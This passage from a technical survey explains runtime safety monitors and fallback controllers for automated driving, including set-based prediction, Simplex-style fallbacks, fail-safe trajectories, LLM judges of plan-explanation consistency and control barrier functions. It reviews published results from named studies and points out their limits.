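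Set-based prediction replaces the single forecast with every motion that the other road user could legally and physically make. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, justify this on the grounds that probabilistic methods can estimate the risk of a collision but cannot prove that a plan is free of one. The program calculates a reachable set for each future moment, meaning all the places the other vehicle could be. It accepts the plan if the car never overlaps these sets. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, who applied the method to pedestrians, stress that the plan stays safe even when people depart from the most likely prediction.

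The set of positions a leading car could reach grows quickly. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s and may brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s², it will be 16 to 21 metres further on after one second and 25 to 69 metres further on after three. If it starts 30 metres ahead of the follower and brakes as hard as it can, it stops 55 metres ahead of the follower's starting position. A follower that holds 20 m/s reaches that point in 2.75 seconds. A set-based check would therefore reject a plan to hold 20 m/s for five seconds, even though following another car at 30 metres is ordinary.

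The remedy is to check only the start of the plan, followed by an emergency stop. If the monitor checks half a second of the plan and then braking at 6 m/s², the car stops after about 43 metres and the plan passes. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) bases the length of the check on the duration of such a fail-safe manoeuvre. Gentler braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the sets have more time to grow and the car drives more cautiously in ordinary conditions.

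A set of predicted motions includes only what its assumptions allow, so a set of legal motions leaves out a driver running a red light. CommonRoad's prediction tool, *SPOT*, drops an assumption about a road user as soon as it detects that the road user has violated it, which enlarges the predicted area. Gressenbuch and Althoff object that at a red light this detection may come too late, so they tried to predict violations.

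Another gap is road users whom the sensors cannot detect. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) include in their predictions road users who might be hidden, such as behind a parked lorry. A car that assumes the worst about every hidden space drives very slowly. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* reduces this effect by recording what the sensors have already covered, since a car cannot be in a space that was empty a moment ago unless it had time to get there. Koschi and Althoff showed in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* that the predicted sets can also shrink if the program accounts for how drivers react to each other.

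Developers can reserve the sets for checking collisions, where a missed case could kill someone, and check rules such as not holding up traffic against the most likely future.

### Monitors that start from camera images

All these checks need a list of objects with positions, but a model that turns images directly into a trajectory may not produce one. Separate perception software can instead build a scene graph, which the monitor uses to evaluate the rule's conditions. Errors in the graph can make the verdict wrong, so Toledo and colleagues tested their correction system with both perfect and real perception.

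A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, could check some conditions that are hard to program, such as whether a school bus has its stop arm out. Its answer would become one of the true-or-false statements in the formula. A wrong answer could send the car past the bus, as in the Austin incident. Vision-language models can also compare whole plans. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) mentions a system for robots working at a table that simulates the outcomes of several action sequences. A vision-language model then picks a sequence whose outcome fits the robot's written plan.

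*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) evaluates temporal rules on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network encodes an image, so it doesn't need named objects. In a simple simulated navigation task, its verdicts on rules about reaching and avoiding places agreed with the true ones more than 96% of the time. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of real events it found with the share of its detections that were correct, were lower, at 0.80 to 0.85. Agreement tends to be higher than F1 when events are rare, because it also counts the cases in which nothing happened. A real street contains far more that could confuse such a monitor than this simulation did.

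### Comparing a model's reasoning with its plan

Yu, Feng and Elbaum check a driving model's trajectory against the model's written explanation. If the model writes "change lane left" but the trajectory stays in the lane, something has gone wrong, and a monitor can detect this without any traffic rule.

Alpamayo 1.5 generated 150 explanations, each with a 6.4-second trajectory, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. Human annotators removed 50 explanations as unreliable, mostly for misdescribing the scene. Of the remaining 100 trajectories, 26 did not match their explanations.

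The simplest of their monitors uses a dictionary to match phrases with movements. A second gives the explanation and the waypoints to a language model, called the judge, which scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. The third, lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane, which matters on bends. In one scene the explanation was to nudge left around a bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right. Within its lane, the car had moved left, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

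| Monitor | Judge | Inconsistent plans caught, of 26 | False alarms, of 74 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | None | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Waypoints only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Jev is fast because it returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It almost keeps up with ten plans a second, but it raised an alarm on 30% of the consistent plans. At that rate, a car whose plans were all consistent would get about three false alarms every second. With a different judge, a small Qwen model, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but cut the share of inconsistent plans caught from 88% to 60%.

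A plan can be inconsistent with its explanation and still be safe. The annotators judged nine of the 100 trajectories unsafe, and seven of these were inconsistent with their explanations. The lane-aware monitor caught those seven with every judge. With Opus as the judge, it also raised alarms on 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. A simple proximity monitor, which raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach within two seconds, caught four of the nine, with 33 false alarms. Yu and colleagues note that their simulator lacked some of the information that stronger safety monitors need, so the proximity monitor is a weak baseline. In a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor flagged between seven and ten, depending on the judge.

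The results also depend on people having sorted the explanations at the start, which would not happen in a car on the road. One discarded explanation called for nudging left to overtake, towards an oncoming car. A trajectory that did this would be consistent with the explanation, so it would pass the monitor. The method is therefore better suited to supplementing a check on distances and traffic rules than to replacing it.

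### How monitors fail

A rule such as "if a car is dangerously close ahead, brake" holds trivially whenever the system detects no such car, even if one is there. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta measured this effect in InterFuser, a learned driving agent, on a simulated motorway. InterFuser crashed into a car in front in 62 of 288 runs. The researchers checked two versions of a braking rule, one using the true positions of other cars and the other using the agent's own estimates.

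In the moments before impact, the agent broke the first version of the rule in 57 crashes and the second in 52. In the other five, it failed to brake in real danger but did not break the second version, because its estimates showed no danger at those moments. A monitor that relied on the same estimates would not have raised an alarm.

Goyal and colleagues also had a perception rule that limited the error in the estimated positions. The agent broke this rule before 58 of the 62 crashes, but it broke the rule in 169 runs altogether, at least 107 of which did not end in a crash. As a crash warning, the rule would therefore have raised many false alarms. Checking it also requires the true positions, which only a simulator can supply. On the road, the nearest substitute is a second set of sensors and software that does not share the first set's mistakes.

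Limited detection range causes the same problem. InterFuser's perception did not detect anything more than 20 metres away. In the earlier example the safe distance was 22.0 metres, so a lead vehicle 21 metres ahead would be too close, but a monitor using this perception would not apply the rule. If monitors reported "condition not detected" separately from "satisfied", engineers could notice, for example, that a stop-sign rule had not applied once in a week of city driving.

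A monitor that detects a traffic light can still miss a violation if it links the light to the wrong lane. In *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025) built a monitor that found every relevant light within 76 metres in simulation and reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds. At less than 25 metres, however, it had trouble telling the relevant light from its neighbours. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so the confusion begins at about the point where the car must start braking to stop at the light. If the monitor picks a neighbouring green light, the rule about red lights holds trivially, even when the car's own light is red.

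At 20 m/s, a car travels about a metre before the traffic-light monitor responds and 75 metres before the DeepSeek judge does. Even fast monitors can fall behind if they have to check many candidate plans. Ulus reports that evaluating one state takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds, and that a system may generate thousands of candidates with hundreds of states each. At 100 nanoseconds per state, checking 1,000 candidates of 300 states each against a single rule takes 30 milliseconds. Four such rules would overrun a 100-millisecond cycle unless their monitors shared calculations or ran in parallel.

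Finally, a monitoring component that also limits control commands can make driving worse even if it never raises an alarm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Scene Narration*, gave a driving model in CARLA a component that checked for conflicts of direction near junctions and also limited the control commands. The check found no conflicts on their 16 routes. But when they combined the component with a method that gave the model better descriptions of the scene, the component cut short evasive manoeuvres and lowered the driving score.

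## Blocking an unsafe plan and choosing another

When a monitor rejects a plan, the car needs another within a fraction of a second. The new plan can come from a simpler controller that engineers trust more than the learned one. Deciding when to switch to the simpler controller is the hard part.

### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described such a design, known as the Simplex architecture, in 2001. According to Crenshaw (2008), the system switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one to combine the features of the first with the safety of the second.

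*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting programs. Suppose engineers have proved a slow program correct but can prove nothing about a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, prevent it from adding, deleting or changing items, and then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

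Driving is harder because there is often no quick test of whether a command is correct, and a car can't undo a bad one. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. If the trusted controller could still keep the system stable from that state, the command goes ahead, even if nobody can tell whether it is a good one. Yang, Islam and colleagues call the set of states that pass this check the recoverable region, and find it using a type of mathematical safety proof called a barrier certificate.

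Suppose a car approaches a stop line at 10 m/s, and the trusted controller brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 8.3 metres to stop, but switching to the trusted controller with 8.3 metres left could be too late. If the complex controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds and may accelerate at 2 m/s², the car could travel another metre and reach 10.2 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 8.7 metres, so the system has to switch with about 9.7 metres left. Any delay in switching adds to this distance. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) points out that existing methods for designing backup controllers set no real-time deadline for getting the system back on course.

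Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller is based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle. An aircraft's backup controller has to keep it flying, whereas most fallbacks for cars stop the car.

### A stopping plan in reserve

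In traffic, the recoverable region keeps changing because it depends on where other road users are and what they might do. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, therefore compute new fail-safe trajectories during the drive. A fail-safe trajectory ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. The car may follow a plan only if it begins with a stretch of the controller's own plan and continues with a fail-safe trajectory, and both parts have been verified to avoid every position that other road users could legally reach.

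The fail-safe trajectory branches off at the last moment when a collision-free way out is certain to exist. In the earlier car-following example, the car drives at 20 m/s and the leader could stop as little as 55 metres ahead of the car's present position. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for 21.7 metres, or nearly 1.1 seconds, before it has to brake.

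A tenth of a second later, the controller proposes a new plan. If the leader has kept its speed, the same calculation again lets the car hold its speed for 1.1 seconds before braking, and a new stopping plan replaces the old one. If the new plan fails the check, or the check doesn't finish in time, the car continues with the old plan, holding its speed for the remaining second and then braking. This is safe because the old plan already allowed for everything the leader could legally do.

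The stopping plan must therefore be ready before the car needs it. If the program started looking for one only after a plan was rejected, it might run out of time or find that no safe stop was left. The argument also requires the car to start in a safe state, because the car has no earlier plan to fall back on if the first is rejected.

Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW 7-series, in some cases with random steering and acceleration inputs. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies its method to recorded urban scenes, using a planner that was unaware of other traffic. The car still executed only safe trajectories. These tests are a good way to check whether safety depends on the controller, but a poor way to measure how much the method would change a good controller's driving. Pek and Althoff do report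 that their method did not make the car overly conservative in recorded urban traffic.

The guarantee covers what Pek and colleagues call legal safety, meaning the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. It also depends on the sensors, which Pek and Althoff assume detect obstacles as soon as they enter the car's field of view. They rule out machine learning for planning the fail-safe trajectories themselves, because the planner must meet strict deadlines and be open to audit.

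### SafetyNet

In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) added a lighter fallback to a neural planner and drove the combined system on public roads. The planner had learned to imitate 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. The system ran three groups of checks on each plan.

| Group | Grounds for rejecting a plan |
|---|---|
| Physical limits | Too much acceleration, curvature or jerk (a rapid change in acceleration), or too abrupt steering |
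| Traffic rules | Running a stop sign or red light, violating right of way, or leaving the drivable surface |
| Collision risk | Overlapping another road user's predicted position, or leaving too little distance or time |

If a plan passed, the car followed it unchanged. If it failed, the software generated alternatives along the lane. Some held a speed, some kept a distance from the vehicle ahead, and some made an emergency stop. The software ran the same checks on these and chose the passing alternative closest to the model's plan.

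Suppose the model plans to hold 10 m/s, which puts the car 10, 20 and 30 metres ahead after one, two and three seconds. A candidate that slows at 1 m/s² reaches 9.5, 18 and 25.5 metres. An emergency stop at 6 m/s² reaches 7 metres after one second and stops at 8.3. The distance from the original plan, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is about 5 metres for the gentle candidate and 25 for the stop. The car therefore slows gently if that plan passes, and makes the emergency stop only if no nearer candidate passes. But the formula does not include extra safety margin, so the chosen plan may only just pass.

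In simulation, the fallback changed the number of events per 1,000 miles as follows.

| Event | Model alone | With fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close call | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The car was counted as driving passively when it was more than 5 m/s slower than the recorded human driver and further back on the road. Vitelli and colleagues regard the 29.5% increase in passive driving as a necessary trade-off. Uncomfortable braking fell even though the layer itself brakes, because the physical checks also reject the model's own jerky plans.

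The model drove poorly on its own, with a collision about every 11 miles, although the count includes coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the road. It cut corners and misjudged the size of large vehicles such as buses. With the fallback, it still had a collision about every 217 miles. A better planner would leave fewer collisions to prevent, so the same layer would bring less benefit to offset the passive driving.

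The fallback also kept collisions close to zero for planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving. Vitelli and colleagues conclude that a team could safely deploy an immature planner this way. However, a weak planner fails more checks, so the fallback would presumably control the car much more often.

The fallback was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time on more than 150 miles of public roads in downtown San Francisco, with safety drivers on board. This figure, like a count of interventions, doesn't measure how far the car departed from the model's plans.

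In one simulated failure, the car followed an accepted plan that took it close to the line separating it from oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could not keep a comfortable distance to the side. Vitelli and colleagues attribute the failure to checks that set no limit on how close the car could get to a lane boundary and did not fully allow for prediction errors.

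In Simplex terms, the layer had let the model drive the car out of the region where the fallback worked. SafetyNet generates its alternatives only after rejecting a plan. Before the car moved towards the line, Pek and Althoff's method would have required an escape manoeuvre that avoided the oncoming vehicle whatever legal motion it made.

### Filtering and re-scoring candidate plans

A gentler approach is to start with many candidate plans, remove the unsafe ones and let the learned part of the system choose among the rest. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner that did this on the Las Vegas Strip. Conventional software usually generates 50 to 150 candidates, ranging from hard braking to moderate acceleration. A neural network trained on human driving then scores those that pass the safety filter.

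The filter tests whether the car would stay at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle ahead if it followed the candidate for one second and then braked at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle braked at 3.5 m/s². If both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s, a candidate that holds this speed needs a gap of about 21 metres. Like Pek and Althoff's check, the filter tests the start of a plan followed by a stop, but it assumes one reaction from other drivers instead of considering every legal one. The car can brake harder than 2.5 m/s², which leaves some reserve if the vehicle ahead behaves worse than assumed.

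In simulation, the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1% and tailgating from 1.7% to 0.6%. The progress and comfort scores fell slightly, from 0.986 to 0.971 and from 0.830 to 0.815. However, collisions were so rare that the drop in their rate is based on little data, and the other vehicles replayed recorded drives without reacting to the car. On the Strip, the operator took over twice for undesired behaviour in 11 miles without the filter and never for that reason in 8.5 miles with it, but those distances are too short for a comparison.

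Instead of deleting a bad candidate, a system can make it less attractive. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, present a planner that samples 512 trajectories the car could physically drive and predicts a cost between 0 and 100 for each one at each time step. An outside source, such as a traffic-rule monitor, can add a penalty E between 0 and 1, which changes the cost C to:

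```
(1 − E) · C  +  E · 100
```

A penalty of 0.5 raises the cost of a step from 20 to 60, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 100. The planner sorts the trajectories into groups of similar manoeuvres and blends each group into one plan, giving lower-cost trajectories more weight. It then chooses the plan from the group with the lowest cost.

Abouelazm and colleagues illustrate this with a red light that roadside equipment reported to the car by radio. Every plan from SparseDrive, another learned planner, entered the area protected by the light. Re-scoring the plans could not help because none of them was lawful. The new planner found a lawful plan because its candidates were more varied. On German driving logs, the endpoints of its plans were 11.9 metres apart on average, compared with 3.4 for SparseDrive and 3.3 for Alpamayo 1.5. The earlier option of generating more plans from Alpamayo may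 therefore produce many near-copies of the same bad plan.

This cost repair makes a violation unlikely but doesn't forbid it. By default, the planner averages the cost over the whole trajectory. If a six-step trajectory has a cost of 20 at every step, breaking a rule at one step raises that step's cost to 100 but the average only to 33, so the planner still ranks it above a lawful trajectory with an average of 40. An STL robustness value would reveal the violation, because it depends on the worst step. The planner also doesn't score the blended plan again. And if all 512 trajectories break the rule at every step, they all have a cost of 100 and the planner still outputs one. The only evidence for the repair is one illustrated scene, so a developer would still want a check that can block the final plan.

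A filter can also reject every candidate. If another car cuts in one metre ahead, all of DriveIRL's candidates fail because the gap is already below the 1.5-metre minimum. The system then needs a separate rule, such as braking as hard as possible or searching for a new kind of manoeuvre.

### AutoAgent0

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a layer that searches for a way forward before it resorts to braking. It fits around existing driving models without retraining them. Separate perception software locates obstacles, and a verifier gives each plan a score:

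```
gates × (5·T + 5·P + 2·L) / 12
```

T is 1 if the plan leaves enough time before a possible collision and 0 if not. P measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the plan ends near the centre of a lane. The gates are factors that can reduce the whole score. The score drops to zero if there is a predicted collision or too little time before a collision with a pedestrian, and it drops by half if the plan ends on the hard shoulder.

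The layer admits plans that score at least 0.43. If two of the three terms are zero, the plan fails because the remaining term contributes at most 5/12 (0.42). But a plan with too short a time to collision with another vehicle can still score 7/12 (0.58) and pass. In the main set-up, the verifier also checks the road and lane only at the plan's endpoint, so it would miss a plan that cut across a pavement on the way. *AutoAgent0* therefore presents admission as meeting the configured rules, not as proof that the whole trajectory is safe.

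If no plan passes, a vision-language model receives images from the front camera and the reasons for the rejection. It picks from up to 15 manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing and borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle. Ordinary software then generates versions with different speeds and sideways offsets, and the verifier checks them. If they all fail, the vision-language model receives the new reasons for rejection and picks again. The comparison tests allowed at most three calls to the model per episode. In one run, the system tried to pass a blockage on the right, reversed to make room, and then passed it on that side.

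The layer monitors each manoeuvre as the car carries it out, and can interrupt it if a hazard appears or the car stops making progress. After the manoeuvre ends, the driving model can resume control as soon as one of its plans passes the layer's check.

The researchers added the parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned driving model, and tested each version on 200 CARLA routes, half of which contained unusual hazards.

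| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With verifier and braking | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| Also with improved perception | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Also with recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |

The verifier and braking prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because some cars stopped permanently. Recovery manoeuvres got cars moving again but nearly tripled the remaining collisions, though there were still only a third as many as with the driving model alone.

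Raising the admission threshold has a similar drawback. On 34 routes, the strictest setting produced no collisions but 12 timeouts, while the default produced two of each. A setting of 0.45 instead of 0.43 led to five collisions, probably by chance, so the test does not show which threshold is best.

*AutoAgent0* also compares the layer with braking based on RSS, the safe-distance model described earlier. On 160 routes, RSS braking lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, while AutoAgent0 raised it to 83.8%. RSS braking took effect only if it scored higher than the driving model's plan, so this is not a fair test of RSS as designed. In one scene, RSS called for braking because animals were crossing the road, but the driving model's plan scored higher and the car hit them.

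The delay in choosing a recovery is a bigger problem. A typical request to Claude Opus 5, the vision-language model in the main tests, took 4.7 seconds, and the simulator paused while the layer waited for a decision. A real car at 10 m/s would travel 47 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its results do not show that the layer would protect a car during such a delay.

If the search fails, the car brakes as a last resort. This braking does not have to reach the 0.43 threshold and, according to *AutoAgent0*, lacks the assurance of a verified plan. By contrast, Pek and Althoff's car brakes along a path that the software has already checked. The two ideas could be combined, with the car following a verified stopping plan while the vision-language model looks for a way round.

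### When stopping is the wrong response

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues show that a cautious braking rule can have very bad results. They enforced several sets of rules on learned driving agents on a simulated motorway. There were 210 crashes without the rules and one with them, but 200 of the 210 involved agents that the developers had trained to crash.

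On a single lane, the ordinary agent did not crash even without rules, and it covered 0.97 kilometres in 100 seconds. It covered only 0.08 kilometres under the strictest rule, which made it brake whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead was smaller than a car would need at top speed behind a stationary vehicle. The rule slowed the car until it lost sight of the vehicle ahead. The rule then no longer applied, but the agent itself slowed to a standstill. With a rule based on the actual speeds, it covered 0.89 kilometres, and adding an instruction to speed up on a clear road raised this to 1.44, still without a crash.

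Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous and may also be illegal. The German motorway rules formalised by Maierhofer and colleagues limit stopping, braking without reason and holding up traffic. A layer that stops the car to prevent a minor violation of another rule could break all three, yet the car would still score perfectly if compliance were measured only for the rule the layer was enforcing.

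Hard braking also endangers people behind. Suppose the driver behind is also travelling at 20 m/s, reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², that driver needs a gap of 38 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², about 7 metres is enough. Legal safety concerns only who causes a crash, so the guarantee still holds if a driver who is following too closely runs into the car, even though people may be hurt. An emergency stop after a false alarm creates this danger for no benefit.

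The layer must consider where the car will stop as well as how hard it brakes. For example, a 5-metre car may be approaching a railway crossing 12 metres wide. Once the car is too close to stop before the tracks, it can stop safely only on the far side, with its front bumper at least 17 metres beyond the near edge. If queued traffic fills that space, braking leaves the car on the tracks. The layer therefore has to check that the far side is clear while the car can still stop before the crossing, which means at least 16.7 metres away for a car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 3 m/s². Pek and Althoff's requirement that a plan end in a safe state can cover this case only if the map marks the crossing as a place where the car must not stop.

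## Making the smallest correction to a command or waypoint

A checking layer can often correct a violation without replacing the whole plan. If a model speeds up towards a red light, the layer can leave the steering alone and change the acceleration command only as much as the rules require.

### The nearest allowed command

M4PC, Toledo and colleagues' system for correcting commands on the road, uses the simpler kind of rule described earlier, which sets a permitted range for the command. If several rules apply at once, M4PC takes the overlap of their ranges. If a command falls outside that overlap, M4PC moves it to the nearest point inside. M4PC needs only the sensor data and the final command, so it can treat the controller as a black box.

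Acceleration commands run from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). Suppose the light is red and the model outputs +1.0. The red-light rule allows −1.00 to −0.25, so M4PC sends −0.25. A command of −0.6 would have passed. If a stop sign within 10 metres also applies to the moving car, its rule allows only −1.00, so the overlap shrinks to that value and the car brakes fully. (The paper illustrates the method with a correction from +1 to −0.25 at a stop sign, which does not match its own list of rules.)

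The nearest allowed command may satisfy a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. The range from −1.00 to −0.25 also applies when something is within 10 metres ahead in the car's lane. If −1 means braking at 8 m/s² and the scale is linear, −0.25 means braking at 2 m/s². A car braking at that rate from 10 m/s would hit a stationary obstacle 10 metres away at 7.7 m/s, even though its command would have complied with M4PC's rule at every step.

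### M4PC in simulation

Toledo and colleagues tested M4PC on three driving systems in CARLA. TCP is a single neural network that outputs commands, InterFuser combines a network with a hand-written controller, and Pylot has separate modules for perception, planning and control. They applied only the two stop-sign rules to TCP, four rules about obstacles, traffic lights and clear roads to InterFuser, and five drawn from both groups to Pylot.

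One version of M4PC used perfect scene data from the simulator, and the other used UniAD, a perception network. For TCP and InterFuser, the comparison also included a model retrained with T4PC, the earlier method that teaches a network to follow such rules. Each version drove ten routes five times. The table gives the average number of infractions per run and CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

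| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions | Red lights run | Stop signs run | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP alone | 76.86 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| TCP retrained with T4PC | 78.23 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| TCP + M4PC, perfect data | 87.16 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| TCP + M4PC, real perception | 79.99 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| InterFuser alone | 59.41 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
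| InterFuser retrained with T4PC | 64.05 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| InterFuser + M4PC, perfect data | 69.74 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| InterFuser + M4PC, real perception | 60.14 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Pylot alone | 68.96 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Pylot + M4PC, perfect data | 80.53 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pylot + M4PC, real perception | 75.38 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

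The clearest result is for TCP at stop signs. Over 50 runs, its infractions fell from 55 to 6 with perfect data and to 10 with real perception, while the retrained model committed 47. The comparison is a little unfair to retraining because it uses one retrained model picked at random. Toledo and colleagues averaged over several retrained models in the original T4PC study and reported a 38% reduction in stop-sign infractions. Even the best group in that study averaged 0.54 per run.

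During training, T4PC penalises the distance between the network's command and the allowed range, which is the same distance M4PC would move the command on the road. Developers could therefore use both methods, retraining with T4PC so that M4PC has fewer corrections to make. However, retraining requires access to the network's weights, and for InterFuser it also required a second network to imitate the hand-written controller.

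TCP's vehicle collisions rose from 5 to 11 with real perception. Toledo and colleagues attribute this to enforcing only stop-sign rules, and suggest adding rules against collisions. But with perfect data the same two rules led to only 2 collisions, so the choice of rules can't be the whole explanation. Perception errors may also have contributed, because one of the rules makes a stopped car set off if the next 7 metres are clear. If UniAD missed a car there, M4PC would drive towards it, and the researchers report that UniAD struggles to detect very close objects.

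InterFuser never got blocked without M4PC, but with it, InterFuser got blocked in 13 of 50 runs with perfect data and in 6 with real perception. In some scenes, another road user was stuck in front of the car. InterFuser alone would slowly push forward, collide and continue, whereas M4PC held it back. Toledo and colleagues count this as a sign that M4PC prioritizes safety, and leave finding a way round to the planner. Waiting is better than colliding, but InterFuser's planner evidently did not find a way round, and rules that limit only acceleration can't provide one.

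M4PC's effect on red-light violations depends heavily on perception. In 50 runs, InterFuser ran 21 red lights without correction, 2 with correction based on perfect data, and 21 with correction based on real perception. In discussing Pylot, Toledo and colleagues suspect that UniAD misses distant lights. But even with perfect data, Pylot ran 19 red lights, down from 27, although M4PC guarantees that each corrected command lies in the allowed range. This may be partly because the red-light rule permits gentle braking, since Pylot ran no stop signs under the rule that requires full braking.

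The results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of TCP's stop-sign infractions was 1.23 without M4PC and 0.40 with M4PC and real perception, but the improvement over 50 runs is still clear. For vehicle collisions, the standard deviations were 0.36 and 0.55, so the rise from 0.10 to 0.22 could be due to chance. Driving scores had standard deviations of 22 to 35 points. Toledo and colleagues call TCP's 10-point gain with perfect data significant at p = 0.0504, which is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. With real perception, the three systems' gains of 3.1, 0.7 and 6.4 points are too small to distinguish from chance.

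UniAD is also too slow to run at high rates on the road. In preliminary work, M4PC still reduced serious infractions when it ran once a second. But at 10 m/s, a car covers 10 metres between checks, which is the distance at which the stop-sign rule begins to apply.

### Calculating the range from the car's motion

The developer of an M4PC rule has to choose numbers such as 10 metres and −0.25 in advance. A control barrier function instead gives a limit that depends on the car's present state. It is a function, h, that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the condition that every command must meet:

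```
rate of change of h  ≥  −α(h)
```

Here α is an increasing function that is zero when h is zero. Well inside the safe region, h can fall quickly. Near the edge it can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall.

For a stop line, h can be the distance the car would have to spare if it braked as hard as it can. If d is the distance to the line, v the speed and b the maximum braking, then h = d − v²/(2b). With an acceleration of a, h changes at a rate of −v·(1 + a/b). If α(h) is simply γ·h, where γ is a constant, the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

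```
a  ≤  b · (γ·h / v − 1)
```

The next table applies this to a car travelling at 10 m/s, with b = 6 m/s² and γ = 1 per second.

| Distance to line | h | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 15.7 m | 3.4 m/s² |
| 18.3 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² |
| 12 m | 3.7 m | −3.8 m/s² |
| 8.3 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

This makes the braking gentler in the first stop-line example, where a check on the final command led to braking at 6 m/s². With the barrier function, the correction begins after about 2.4 seconds instead of 3.8, and the braking peaks just below 3 m/s². The car stops about half a metre short of the line.

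The constant γ determines how early the correction begins. A car travelling at a constant 10 m/s must start braking 28.3 metres from the line if γ is 0.5, 18.3 metres if γ is 1, and 10.3 metres if γ is 5. At 28.3 metres, many drivers would still be coasting. All three settings keep the car behind the line, so the safety proof is no basis for choosing among them.

To find the smallest correction, a program solves an optimisation problem at each step:

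```
minimise     ½ · |u − u_model|²
subject to   rate of change of h under u  ≥  −α(h)
```

The model's command is u_model and the corrected command is u. Because the condition is linear in the command, the problem is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. For a single acceleration command, the solution is the nearest allowed value, as in M4PC. If u contains both steering and acceleration, the program can divide the correction between them. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this kind of program for use in cars.

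Ames and colleagues prove that a controller keeps the system in the safe region if it always meets the condition and its commands vary smoothly enough. If noise pushes the system out, meeting the same condition drives it back. Both results depend on a model of how the vehicle responds to commands, which is needed to calculate the rate of change of h. Suppose a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s then needs 12.5 metres to stop. At 12 metres from the line it can no longer stop in time, but the formula with b = 6 still gives 3.7 metres to spare.

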